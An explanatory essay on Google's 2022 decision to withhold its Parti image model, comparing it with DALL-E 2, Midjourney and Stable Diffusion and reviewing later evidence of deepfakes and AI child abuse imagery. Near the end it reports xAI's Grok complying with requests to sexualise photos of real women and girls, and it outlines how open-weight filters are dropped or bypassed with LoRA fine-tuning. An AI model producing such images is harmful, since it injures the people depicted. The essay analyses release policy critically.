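# Google's June 2022 decision to withhold the Parti text-to-image model

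## What was Parti, and what did Google publish and hold back?

Parti, short for Pathways Autoregressive Text-to-Image, is a model that generates images from written descriptions. Google Research presented it on 22 June 2022 with a paper and a web page of sample images. On that page, it declined to release the models, code or data for public use "without further safeguards in place", citing worries about bias, unsafe content and faked photographs. Google had announced Imagen, another text-to-image model, shortly before and had withheld it too. *Google's Parti*, a Weights & Biases post published on 22 June, called the Parti announcement "sudden and a little unexpected".

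Parti was a text-to-image model, a trained system that produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Google published a paper on Parti and a set of test prompts. It withheld the weights, the code and its own training data, and it did not offer hosted access. The paper explains the method, which specialists with enough computing power can use to try to rebuild the model. Outsiders can use the test prompts to test other models the same way. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and they matter most in practice because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without permission. Code for training or running the model would have saved people a lot of work in rebuilding it, but code can't produce images without weights. The training data would have let outsiders examine what the model learned from. With hosted access, people could have used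 Parti through an app or a programming interface, while Google kept the weights and could still refuse requests.

### From a sentence to a picture

Parti is an autoregressive model, meaning it produces its output one piece at a time, conditioning each piece on those before it. Most language models write text this way. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) treat image generation as a kind of translation from English into a vocabulary of picture fragments. Imagen, by contrast, is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise from a random pattern step by step.

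The picture fragments come from a tokenizer, a separate network named ViT-VQGAN. A 256×256-pixel colour picture holds 196,608 raw values (red, green and blue for every pixel), which is a very long sequence to predict. The tokenizer shortens this to a string of 1,024 image tokens, one for each position in a 32×32 grid, so each token stands for a patch of about 8×8 pixels. It represents each position by the closest entry in a fixed visual vocabulary of 8,192 entries, which it learned from the training pictures. The tokenizer's decoder turns the string back into pixels. To sharpen the results, Google's team froze the encoder and the vocabulary and then trained a much larger decoder, with about 600 million parameters compared with roughly 30 million for the whole original tokenizer.

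One of the paper's showpiece prompts is a 67-word description of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night* that names neither the painting nor the painter. It asks for an oil painting of a blue night sky "with roiling energy", a crescent moon, a distant village, a flame-like cypress and a church spire. Parti splits this into 92 text tokens, within a limit of 128. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, then does the translating. Its encoder reads the text. Its decoder predicts the first image token from the text, the next from the text and that first token, and so on through all 1,024. In symbols, the model learns the probability of a picture $x$ given a text $t$ as

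$$p(x \mid t) = \prod_{i=1}^{1024} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, t)$$

and training adjusts the weights so that the tokens of real captioned pictures become more probable. The tokenizer's decoder turns the finished string into a 256×256 picture, which a small add-on network can enlarge to 1,024×1,024.

Left at that, the pictures would often stray from the prompt. Parti therefore uses classifier-free guidance, in which the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, and the system exaggerates the difference. If $G(z)$ is the output without the text and $G(z,c)$ the output with it, the result is

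$$G(z) + \lambda\,(G(z,c) - G(z))$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the ordinary prediction unchanged; Yu and colleagues used 1.2 for their main benchmark scores. They also generated 16 images per prompt with Parti and used another model, CoCa, to rank them by how well they matched the text. The published scores therefore reflect Parti combined with a ranking model, and a single unranked image would presumably score somewhat worse.

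### Four sizes and their scores

Google trained four versions of Parti on the same data and tested them on MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with short captions. It scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses an image-recognition network to extract features from generated and real pictures, then measures the distance between the two statistical distributions of features, so a lower score is better.

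| Parameters | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | FID on MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 12 | 12 | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 12 | 36 | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 12 | 36 | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 16 | 64 | 7.23 |

Parti's 7.23 was a record, but it only narrowly beat Imagen's 7.27. Yu and colleagues claim a new state of the art in their abstract but later call the two scores comparable, which seems more accurate. A commenter in a forum thread, *Google’s new text-to-image model*, pointed out that the improvement was small and Google had shown no real head-to-head comparison of the two models. FID is also an imprecise measure. On a second set of longer captions, Parti, which had no special training for that set, scored slightly worse than an older model that did (15.97 against 14.12). Yu and colleagues still found Parti's pictures much better by eye, and they warn against relying on FID alone.

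The gains from size shrink towards the top of the range. Going from 750 million to 3 billion parameters lowered the score by 2.61 points, while the nearly sevenfold increase from 3 billion to 20 billion lowered it by 0.87. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) later observed in *Fluid* that scaling up autoregressive models had helped less in vision than in language. The case for the 20-billion-parameter version depends more on human judgments.

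Annotators saw two pictures for the same prompt without knowing which system had drawn which. Five people judged each pair, and the majority decided. They preferred the 20-billion-parameter version to the 3-billion one on realism in 56.8% of cases and on match with the text in 62.7%. Google Research's project page gives 63.2% and 75.9% for this comparison, apparently by mistake. In the paper, those figures are for the 20-billion version against a retrieval baseline, a system that answers a prompt with the closest picture in the training data. The extra 17 billion parameters helped, but considerably less than the web page suggests. They helped most on prompts that called for lettering, unusual viewpoints or imaginary scenes. On the plainest prompts, the larger version had no advantage in realism.

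### The training data

Google trained all four versions of Parti on a mixture of three datasets, of which only LAION-400M was public. *LAION-400M* (2021), which introduced the dataset, describes 400 million pairs of image address and metadata, gathered from the web archive Common Crawl. People download a list of links and captions, plus a tool that fetches the images. Schuhmann (2021) announced the dataset in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, calling it "entirely openly, freely accessible" and warning that it was "non-curated".

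FIT400M is a filtered subset of the 1.8 billion image-and-text pairs that Google had collected for an earlier model, ALIGN. Google Research's *ALIGN* (2021) describes the collection method, which took web images with their alt-text, the words that appear when a picture fails to load, and skipped expensive cleaning. Google kept the collection internal, and the survey *Vision Language Transformers* (2023) lists it as proprietary. JFT-4B, also internal to Google, pairs images with labels. Labels are poor training text for a model that has to follow sentences, and during training Google's team randomly switched between them and captions from another model, SimVLM.

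When Google refused to release data, then, the refusal concerned FIT400M and JFT-4B. LAION-400M was never Google's to withhold.

### What came out in June 2022

The paper describes the model and its training in detail, including the layer counts, the learning rate, the batch size of 8,192 and the 450,000 training steps. A well-funded laboratory could have followed most of the method, except for the use of the two private data collections. Yu and colleagues later published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

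The pictures need more caution. Yu and colleagues say that they selected many of them and developed the prompts over long sessions, repeatedly changing the wording and checking the results. They call this process "growing the cherry tree". Because outsiders could not try the model, the paper walks through one such session, adding details to a scene with a sloth and a van until the model starts to get them wrong. Animals appear so often partly because the team was concerned about pictures of people and used animals in place of human characters. Readers therefore saw rather little of how Parti drew people, which was one of Google's concerns.

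Google put a visible watermark on every Parti picture it released, in the bottom-right corner according to 9to5Google's *Parti is Google’s other text-to-image generator that can ‘accurately reflect world knowledge’*. Google's *How AI creates photorealistic images from text* presents such marks as a way to ensure that people can always recognise a picture by Imagen or Parti. That claim is too strong, since anyone can crop off a corner. Yu and colleagues mention a sturdier option, an imperceptible watermark that would still allow a check of a picture's origin, but they do not report using one.

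The release included examples of Parti's failures. Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind, but its counts were unreliable above that. For "ten red apples", the eight top-ranked pictures in one batch held 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 apples. It mixed up left and right more or less at random. A prompt for a plate with no bananas produced bananas, because the model tended to draw whatever the text mentioned. Lettering often had a few wrong characters, even with simple prompts.

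Google also linked to a data card, which Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* defines as a structured summary of the essential facts about a dataset. The project page has no model card, the corresponding document for a model.

Outsiders could immediately use one part of the release, PartiPrompts, a set of just over 1,600 English prompts. Most are new, and about 7% come from earlier papers. Each has one of 12 category labels and one of 11 labels for what makes it difficult. For example, a prompt for seven dogs at a poker table, two of them turning away, is labeled "animals" and "quantity". Any prompt that includes people is categorized as "people", whatever else it contains, so that later researchers can separate out those prompts to study bias. On the day of the announcement, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face uploaded a copy, *parti-prompts* (2022). In 2026 the benchmark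 tracker Wizwand's *Parti-Prompts* still listed results on the set's 1,632 prompts.

### The repository and the missing weights

The project page links to a GitHub repository. Its front page, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of public repositories, describes the model and the prompt set but gives no instructions for running anything. The Ecosyste.ms record shows that Google created the repository on 16 June 2022 and last changed it on 28 June, after seven commits (saved sets of changes). The record lists no programming language and no tagged versions. The repository has an open licence, Apache 2.0, but does not include the model. As of November 2026, the *parti* page on SourcePulse, a repository tracker, still dated the last commit to four years earlier.

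The repository is too small to contain the weights. It takes up about 7.4 megabytes, whereas at two bytes per parameter, a common way to store weights, even the 350-million-parameter version would need some 700 megabytes and the 20-billion version about 40 gigabytes. Google has not released the weights elsewhere either, and in August 2026 the Google Research page still carried the June 2022 refusal in the present tense. Researchers who want to run an autoregressive image generator themselves have had to use other teams' work, such as LlamaGen, for which Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance published both code and models.

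## Why did Google say it was withholding Parti, and how strong were the reasons?

Google said it was withholding Parti mainly because the model could reproduce stereotypes, produce sexual images, help people fake photographs and mislead viewers from other cultures. Yu and colleagues set out these reasons in section 8 of their paper, and Google Research put a shorter version on the project page. The worries were reasonable, but the only evidence in section 8 about Parti itself is an admission that the model sometimes produced sexual images and an informal test of wedding pictures. Otherwise, Yu and colleagues relied on findings about training data and other models.

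### Stereotypes

Yu and colleagues list stereotyped pictures of lawyers, flight attendants and homemakers among the known biases, but they cite no source and report no test. It isn't clear from their sentence whether they had seen Parti produce such pictures. Google Research was more definite on the project page, writing that such models, "including Parti", produce these stereotypes, but it gave no figures either.

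In what they call "informal testing", Yu and colleagues noticed that prompts mentioning wedding clothes seemed to produce stereotypically female and Western outfits. They don't say how many prompts they tried or how lopsided the results were. They knew of a more systematic method, because they thank the makers of DALL-Eval, an early 2022 test that covers social biases in image generators, in their acknowledgments for help with reproducing its numbers.

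Most of the bias argument therefore rests on the training data, particularly on an audit of LAION-400M, the public part of that data. For *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed everyday words into a search portal that the dataset's makers had put online. Searches for "Asian", "Nigerian", "Aunty" and "Latina" returned images from pornographic websites, and some of the images they found showed rape. The search tool could have been at fault, so they also downloaded the dataset's captions and web addresses and checked them against a list of sexual words. Of the 34,516 entries with "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 34% also had a term from the list in the caption or address. The figure was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "Nun". Of the 11,782 "Desi" entries with a listed term, the dataset's automatic labeling had marked only 164 as unsafe.

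These percentages are rough and may well be too high. The list included "hot" and "adult", and if the check counted parts of words, it would have caught every address containing "photo" or "hotel". Birhane and colleagues write that proper filtering needs much more sophisticated techniques. The pictures they found through the portal are still good evidence that the dataset held such material.

The audit also suggests how stereotypes could get into the data. The makers of LAION-400M had kept a picture and its caption only if CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well images match text, gave the pair a score of at least 0.3. Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28 and would have been filtered out, while one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31 and would have been kept. They chose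 the example to make a point, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

Later work has backed up the findings about the data. In another audit, Birhane and others found hateful text and negative stereotypes in both LAION-400M and a larger successor (summarised in Mozilla Foundation, 2023). In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label almost 200 million pictured people by perceived gender and ethnicity. When the caption contained a crime-related word, the share of men was 57% higher than normal, and the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times normal.

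None of this directly shows that a model trained on the data will draw biased pictures. Girrbach and colleagues note that this link had mostly been assumed. When they tested it on released models, patterns in the data accounted for 60–70% of the variation in gender bias, but their results on race were inconclusive. Google was inferring the link in 2022, and for gender the inference was a good one.

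### Sexual images

Google had direct evidence that Parti could generate sexual content. Yu and colleagues write that they had heavily filtered their main training data to remove "NSFW" (not safe for work) material, a label that mostly means sexual content. They then added the LAION-400M dataset during fine-tuning, a later round of training, which improved the model but also led it to generate NSFW images "in some contexts".

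Google's researchers were reporting something Parti had done, and they could point to a likely cause. But they gave no rate, and "some contexts" could mean explicit requests or innocent ones. The difference affects the choice of safeguard. Prompt filtering, which blocks disallowed requests, would stop many explicit ones. If ordinary prompts about women gave pornographic results, as ordinary searches had in the LAION portal, Google would have needed output filtering to check the finished pictures.

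Google was partly responsible for this problem. Birhane and colleagues published their audit in October 2021, and Yu and colleagues cite it, so the Parti team knew what was in LAION-400M by the time it wrote the paper. Section 8 implies that an earlier version of Parti had not been trained on that dataset, although the paper's description of the training data lists it for all Parti models and mentions no separate stage. If a cleaner version existed, Google could have considered offering it, even at lower quality, but Section 8 does not discuss this option.

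### Faked photographs and miscommunication

Yu and colleagues thought that people could mistake Parti's pictures for real photographs. In a footnote, they cited a blog post about fake holiday photographs made with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Their own results would have been better evidence, because annotators judged Parti's pictures more realistic than real ones retrieved from the training data in most categories of prompt. Choosing between two pictures differs from coming across a fake online, but the result does suggest that Parti was realistic enough to justify the concern.

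Section 8 includes no test of the narrower problem of faking a picture of a particular person. The authors concede that even the invisible watermarks they suggest would not prevent all harm to someone whose likeness appears without consent. A watermark helps viewers who check for it, but it does little for the person in a humiliating picture that everyone already knows is fake.

These concerns also shaped which uses the team allowed and which examples it showed. Yu and colleagues describe Parti as a research prototype, unsuitable for sensitive uses and "not intended to be used for generating images of people". Their examples used animals as stand-ins for people. Bears, wombats and raccoons worked better than geckos or fish, and the team's explanation was that they look more like people, including having paws that look more like hands. When the team reproduced prompts from papers on rival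 models, it left out or reworded some that raised the concerns in section 8. The team was consistently cautious, except that it included a prompt in PartiPrompts for an image of the Beatles crossing Abbey Road.

The argument about miscommunication is the weakest of the four reasons for withholding the model. Yu and colleagues feared that people would use generated pictures to communicate with language learners, people who read little, or speakers of other languages. Wedding clothes and food look different between cultures, so a picture that makes sense to one viewer could mislead another. They cite earlier work on image datasets and object recognition to support this, but report no test in which anyone misread a Parti picture. They call for more research before anyone uses such models as communication aids, including in schools. That advice is sensible, but Google could have released the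 model and included the advice with it.

### The Imagen decision

Google had made much the same case for withholding Imagen a month earlier, in May 2022. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, by Saharia, Chan and colleagues, matches reasons to specific decisions more carefully than the Parti paper does. It attributes the decision not to release code or a public demo mainly to the risk of misuse, such as harassment and misinformation, though it also mentions bias. It attributes the decision not to release Imagen for public use to the model's web training data and the biases the model might inherit from it. Imagen was trained on about 460 million image-text pairs from Google's internal collections and about 400 million from LAION-400M. Saharia and colleagues cite the Birhane audit as a reason for judging the model unsuitable for public use "at this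 time".

In the Imagen paper, Google's researchers report "small scale internal assessments" in which the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, but they give no figures. Google Research's project page, *Imagen*, summarizes the same findings, also without figures.

The team cites only one measured result in support of the decision, a test of realism. Raters saw an Imagen picture and a real photograph for the same caption and chose the one that looked more real. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would choose Imagen about 50% of the time. They chose it 39.5% of the time overall, and 43.9% after the team removed captions with words such as "man", "girl" or "spectators". (The paper's running text gives slightly different figures, 39.2% and 43.6%.) The test used 200 randomly chosen captions and collected 73 ratings per image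 from raters who had passed attention checks.

The 4.4-point gap shows that Imagen's people looked less real than its other subjects. It probably understates the difference, because the overall figure also includes pictures without people. If a third of the pictures contained people, for instance, a rate of about 31% for that third would produce the published figures.

This result doesn't measure social bias. A model could draw flawless faces and still make every doctor a man, or it could draw every group equally badly, and Google published no breakdown by skin tone or gender. The result weakens the argument about deepfakes only slightly. A model that struggles with people is less useful for faking them, but raters still preferred the generated picture to the real one about two times in five.

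### What Google undertook to do

The Parti paper and the project page word the refusal differently. In the paper, Yu and colleagues write that they will not release models, code or data "at this time", which sets no condition for a later release. On the project page, Google Research writes that it will not release them for public use "without further safeguards in place". The page gives no test for when the safeguards would be good enough, so only Google could judge whether it had met this condition. The words "for public use" also left room for private access. The Imagen project page uses both "at this time" and "without further safeguards in place".

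Google's statements that summer also included several undertakings:

| Undertaking | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Measure Parti's biases | "further, careful measurement of model biases" | Yu and colleagues |
| Add safeguards to Parti | "prompt filtering, output filtering and model recalibration" | Yu and colleagues |
| Adapt such models to artists' work | "coordinate with artists" | Yu and colleagues |
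| Develop bias tests for image generators | "explore benchmark evaluations for social and cultural bias" | Saharia and colleagues |
| Find a way to give outsiders access | "explore a framework for responsible externalization" | Saharia and colleagues |
| Build products on both models | "bring user experiences based on these models to the world" | Google |

Most of these undertakings are modest. Promising to "explore" a framework is a weaker commitment than promising to adopt one, and none of the undertakings has a date. Section 8 doesn't define "model recalibration", which presumably means adjusting the mix of pictures the model produces. In its blog post on both models, Google called visible watermarks "an initial step" and said it was already running experiments on how the models represent people and cultures.

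### Which refusals the reasons support

Yu and colleagues give all their concerns as reasons for a single decision to withhold the models, code and data, but the concerns support withholding some of these more strongly than others.

Google's reasons are strongest for withholding the weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its filters, train it further on pictures of one person and ignore the developer's rules, and the developer can't take it back. Prompt and output filtering, two of the safeguards that Google proposed, work reliably only while the developer runs the model. If Google expected those safeguards to solve the problem, it was making a case for hosted access.

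On a hosted service, filters and account bans can reduce the number of sexual images and obvious fakes, but they can't do much about stereotypes. No single picture of a male lawyer is a problem. The stereotype appears only across many pictures, and a filter normally checks one at a time. A service for the general public would have spread Parti's biases to a lot of people, so Google had a fair reason to wait until it had measured them, though a small trial for researchers would have been much less risky.

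Waiting also has a reasonable defence. Birhane and colleagues point out that collecting web data is far easier than cleaning it. The makers of LAION-400M estimated that they could add a billion image-text pairs for every $5,000 they raised, while the curators of ImageNet, an older collection of fewer than 15 million images, had struggled for years to clean theirs. Methods for measuring bias in image generators were also new, and Saharia and colleagues knew of little work on them apart from DALL-Eval.

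The stated reasons do little to justify withholding the code. Code without weights can't produce a fake photograph or a sexual image. A group with the money to train a 20-billion-parameter model could probably write its own code from the paper. Releasing the code would have helped smaller teams build smaller models, perhaps without safeguards, but Yu and colleagues don't make that argument in section 8.

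Concern about bias is arguably a reason to release the private data, since outsiders need to see a dataset to find out what is wrong with it. Consent is a better reason to keep it private, because the people in web pictures had not agreed to appear in a training set and publishing the collection would have exposed them further. Saharia and colleagues mention consent as a general problem with web data, but neither team offers it as a reason for keeping Google's own collections closed. Secrecy also has drawbacks. According to Birhane and colleagues, the makers of LAION-400M wanted to produce an open substitute for the private dataset behind CLIP, and they ended up publishing the material that the audit then found.

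### Outside audits

By refusing all access, Google also prevented the kind of outside audit its researchers said they valued. Saharia and colleagues cite the LAION-400M audit as proof that rigorous dataset audits are useful. That audit was possible only because the dataset was public. Birhane and colleagues strongly criticise the release of LAION-400M, but they credit it with giving outsiders a look at the sort of dataset large technology companies keep hidden. Nobody outside Google could search FIT400M or JFT-4B, Parti's private training data. As a result, most of the criticism fell on the public dataset, and outsiders had to take Google's word that it had filtered its own data well.

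They had some reason to want a check. The same audit criticises Google's ALIGN project, the source of FIT400M, for relying on the size of its dataset to average out bad captions. Google later filtered FIT400M, but section 8 has no details of how.

Outsiders could not audit the model either. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a follow-up audit, describes growing attention to checking trained models as well as datasets. In their 2025 study, for example, Girrbach and colleagues counted patterns in the open dataset, then generated 742,000 pictures with two versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released model, to see whether the same patterns appeared. With hosted access to Parti, outsiders could have done the second part of such a study, if Google had allowed that many requests.

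Google responded to this with documentation and a framework for outside access that it hoped to explore. Yu and colleagues argue that because nobody can predict every use of such a model, it is crucial for developers to document their datasets and models and share the information. Google did publish a detailed paper, a data card and a frank list of failures. Outsiders can learn from such documentation what a developer found, but they can't use it to check the findings. For example, no reader could repeat the wedding test. The framework would have addressed outside checking more directly, since its stated purpose was to balance "the value of external auditing" against the risks of unrestricted access. But it was only a plan, and it appears in the Imagen paper and on the Imagen page, not in section 8 of the Parti paper.

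Without releasing Parti publicly, Google could have let approved researchers send prompts to a model on its own servers, with a limit on requests and a record of each one. This would have kept the weights private and carried little risk of mass misuse. Birhane and colleagues had suggested a similar approach for datasets like LAION-400M, which they said might be released under restrictive licences for research only. The researchers using Parti could have started with the prompts about people in PartiPrompts.

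## What happened when other developers released comparable models?

By the end of September 2022, anyone could sign up to make pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and anyone with a good graphics card could run a rival model, Stable Diffusion, at home. Google had refused to release Parti three months earlier. Its competitors' choices show what else it could have done, and the years since give some idea of the drawbacks of each option.

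### Three releases in 2022

OpenAI gave people access to DALL-E 2 gradually, starting in April 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then adding about 1,000 people a week. On 20 July, it began inviting a million people from its waiting list and introduced prices, according to *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). Users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. OpenAI ended the waiting list in September, when more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million pictures a day, according to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). (The timeline on that page now puts the paid beta in June, which contradicts the announcement dated 20 July.) OpenAI did not release the model's weights during this period, but from 3 November it let developers build the model into their own apps, as it announced in *DALL·E API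 now available in public beta* (2022).

In an archived copy of the September page, OpenAI (2022) writes that real-world use had helped it improve its safety systems. It says it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and had built new ways to detect misuse. OpenAI was describing its own product, so its claims deserve some scepticism, but Google had no outside users of Parti to learn from.

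Midjourney, a small independent lab, also offered hosted access. The Decoder's *Midjourney* reports that Midjourney entered open beta the week after DALL-E 2 and gave each tester 25 free prompts. Testers sent prompts to a bot on the chat platform Discord.

Stable Diffusion was the open-weight release. Researchers at LMU Munich and the software company Runway led the work, and Stability AI, a London startup, trained the model on its computing cluster. Stability AI announced access for about 1,000 researchers on 10 August and released the weights publicly on 22 August, according to ActuIA, a French AI magazine. That was two months after Google presented Parti. The model needed about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had.

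Google unintentionally helped Stability AI develop Stable Diffusion, because it had kept Imagen's weights private but published a paper that competitors could read. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits insights from DALL-E 2 and Imagen. One clear similarity is that Imagen and Stable Diffusion both process the prompt with a pretrained text encoder that stayed frozen while the image model was trained.

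Stability AI argued briefly for openness, mostly on the grounds of access. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive, wrote that open models would enable billions of people to be "more creative, happy and communicative" and expected them to benefit science. The company also promised "new standards of collaboration and reproducibility". A researcher from EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, stressed scientific access. These benefits are real, but they don't address the concern about misuse.

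To limit misuse of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI relied on a licence, a filter and an appeal to users to behave well. The licence, Rombach and Esser's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), allows commercial use but restricts some uses. The programmer Willison (2022), writing a week after the release, lists breaking the law, generating false information, discriminating against people and giving medical advice among the restricted uses. Anyone who passes the model on or builds a service on it has to pass on the licence too.

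### One scale for all five models

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places such choices on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted, accessible through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. More open releases let outsiders study more of the system but give developers less control over its use. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and funded the paper, but she discusses the risks of openness at length.

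| Model | Level at launch | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Fully closed | Read the paper and look at samples |
| Parti | Fully closed | Read the paper, look at samples and reuse the test prompts |
| DALL-E 2 | Hosted | Send prompts, at first after a wait |
| Midjourney | Hosted | Send prompts |
| Stable Diffusion | Staged, then downloadable | Run and alter the model |

Solaiman gives Imagen as an example of a fully closed system, and by her definition Parti is one too. The label slightly understates how open both were, because Google published detailed papers on them, and Solaiman counts a technical paper among the components that help others replicate a system. She found that Google and its sister company DeepMind most often kept their systems closed, while OpenAI more often allowed limited access.

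She classes Stable Diffusion as a staged release because Stability AI offered a hosted version before it released the weights. By her account, though, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

### Why the kind of access decides which safeguards work

Filters work reliably only while the developer runs the model. On a hosted service, the developer can also limit how many pictures each account makes, and if users find a way around a filter, it can fix the filter for everyone at once. People who have downloaded the weights can ignore the filters, limits and fixes.

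Stable Diffusion came with an output filter that was on by default. Stability AI told users in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that they could readily adjust it. They could also leave it out, because it was separate from the image model. Solaiman cites a test in which the filter mainly blocked sexual pictures and let violence and gore through. The licence is also hard to enforce, since Stability AI can't see what people do on their own machines and lawsuits are expensive.

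A developer who publishes weights can build some protection into the model by removing sexual pictures from the training data. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, but people could keep using the earlier versions. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that version 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face at the time of the study.

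Users can also train a model on material its developer left out. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file that changes the model's behaviour. According to Hawkins and colleagues, someone with a 24-gigabyte graphics card can make a LoRA of a particular person in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. They can then share the file with anyone who has the base model.

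The websites that host these files are the main remaining place to stop them. Hawkins and colleagues examined popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a later open-weight model, and found 197 deepfake models on Hugging Face and 1,884 on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Hugging Face forbids content about people who haven't consented. Civitai at the time forbade suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly forbid models that could make them. The two sites also attract different users, so the rules probably explain only part of the gap.

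### The evidence of harm

The same study has the best numbers on deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues counted every model on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders use for models of identifiable people. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Some of the people were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of the 2,083 deepfake models depicted women.

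These figures show how easy the tools are to get, but not how many abusive pictures people made with them. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", and some people presumably wanted harmless portraits of actors. But uploaders had a reason to hide sexual purposes from Civitai, and the study could not count models shared privately.

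Child abuse imagery is the gravest harm. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material and gets it removed, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the increase on 2024 at 14%. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF then assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. Swings this large suggest that the counts partly reflect what analysts happen to find, though the long-term growth is hard to dispute.

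The totals include pictures from any kind of AI tool, so they don't measure how much open weights contributed. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It identifies LoRA as a technique driving the spread of this material. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined a dark-web forum that offered 202 custom models, some trained to reproduce the likenesses of known victims. The people who make and use these custom models need a base model they control, which a hosted service with working filters would not give them.

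Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on pictures from LAION-5B, the larger successor to the LAION-400M dataset that Google used for Parti. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected were child sexual abuse images. He had compared the dataset with databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, used classifiers to find more, and sent suspected matches to child-protection organisations to check. LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in 2024. The entries were a tiny fraction of more than 5 billion, but they confirmed that Google had good reason to worry about uncurated web data.

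The kind of access seems to matter much less for stereotypes. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues generated pictures of people in 146 occupations with DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. All three models overrepresented white people and men relative to US employment figures. DALL-E 2, the hosted model, produced the least diverse pictures.

### Audits and tools that needed the weights

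Researchers benefited greatly from Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, generated 742,000 pictures for their bias study. At OpenAI's 2022 prices, a similar number from DALL-E 2 would have cost about $24,000, assuming four pictures per prompt. OpenAI could also have cut off the researchers' access at any point.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues generated 175 million pictures with Stable Diffusion, using captions of images that appeared many times in its training data. They recovered about a hundred of the training images almost unchanged. Some of the team worked at Google and could also test Imagen. They found that it was more prone to copying than Stable Diffusion, including copying unusual pictures that appeared only once in its training data. Google had not listed this privacy problem among its reasons for withholding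 Imagen. Outside researchers could repeat the Stable Diffusion tests, but they could not have discovered the problem in Imagen because Google kept the model closed.

Open weights also let people build new tools and work on safety. ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala released in 2023, lets users fix a figure's pose or the outlines of a scene. It attaches a trainable copy of part of Stable Diffusion to the frozen original, which requires the weights. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, also from 2023, Gandikota and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion so that it stopped drawing a chosen subject, such as nudity, even without a filter.

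Most Stable Diffusion and Flux variants appear to be innocuous. In a sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, about 90% of the Stable Diffusion variants and about 69% of the Flux variants were neither deepfake models nor openly sexual ones. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers judged the variants by their names and descriptions.

### A hosted service with weak safeguards

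A company that controls its model can still fail to use that control. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has long been in conflict with X, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

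The estimate uses a broad definition of "sexualised", so it isn't comparable with the IWF's counts of illegal material. But it does show how quickly a hosted service can cause harm. Users only had to reply to a post, and didn't need a graphics card, 20 photographs or any technical skill.

But xAI could also change the service for everyone. It limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, and the following week X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. These measures came late, and the first mainly reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool. Still, Stability AI couldn't make such changes to the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded. Hosting a model makes good safeguards possible, but the company still has to build and maintain them.

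### What withholding Parti could have prevented

Google's decision to withhold Parti may have prevented almost no abuse. Two months later, anyone who wanted fake photographs or sexual images could download Stable Diffusion. The first model for generating images of a celebrity appeared on Civitai in November 2022, the month the site launched. The full version of Parti would also have been a poor choice for most abusers, because it was far too big to run on a gaming computer.

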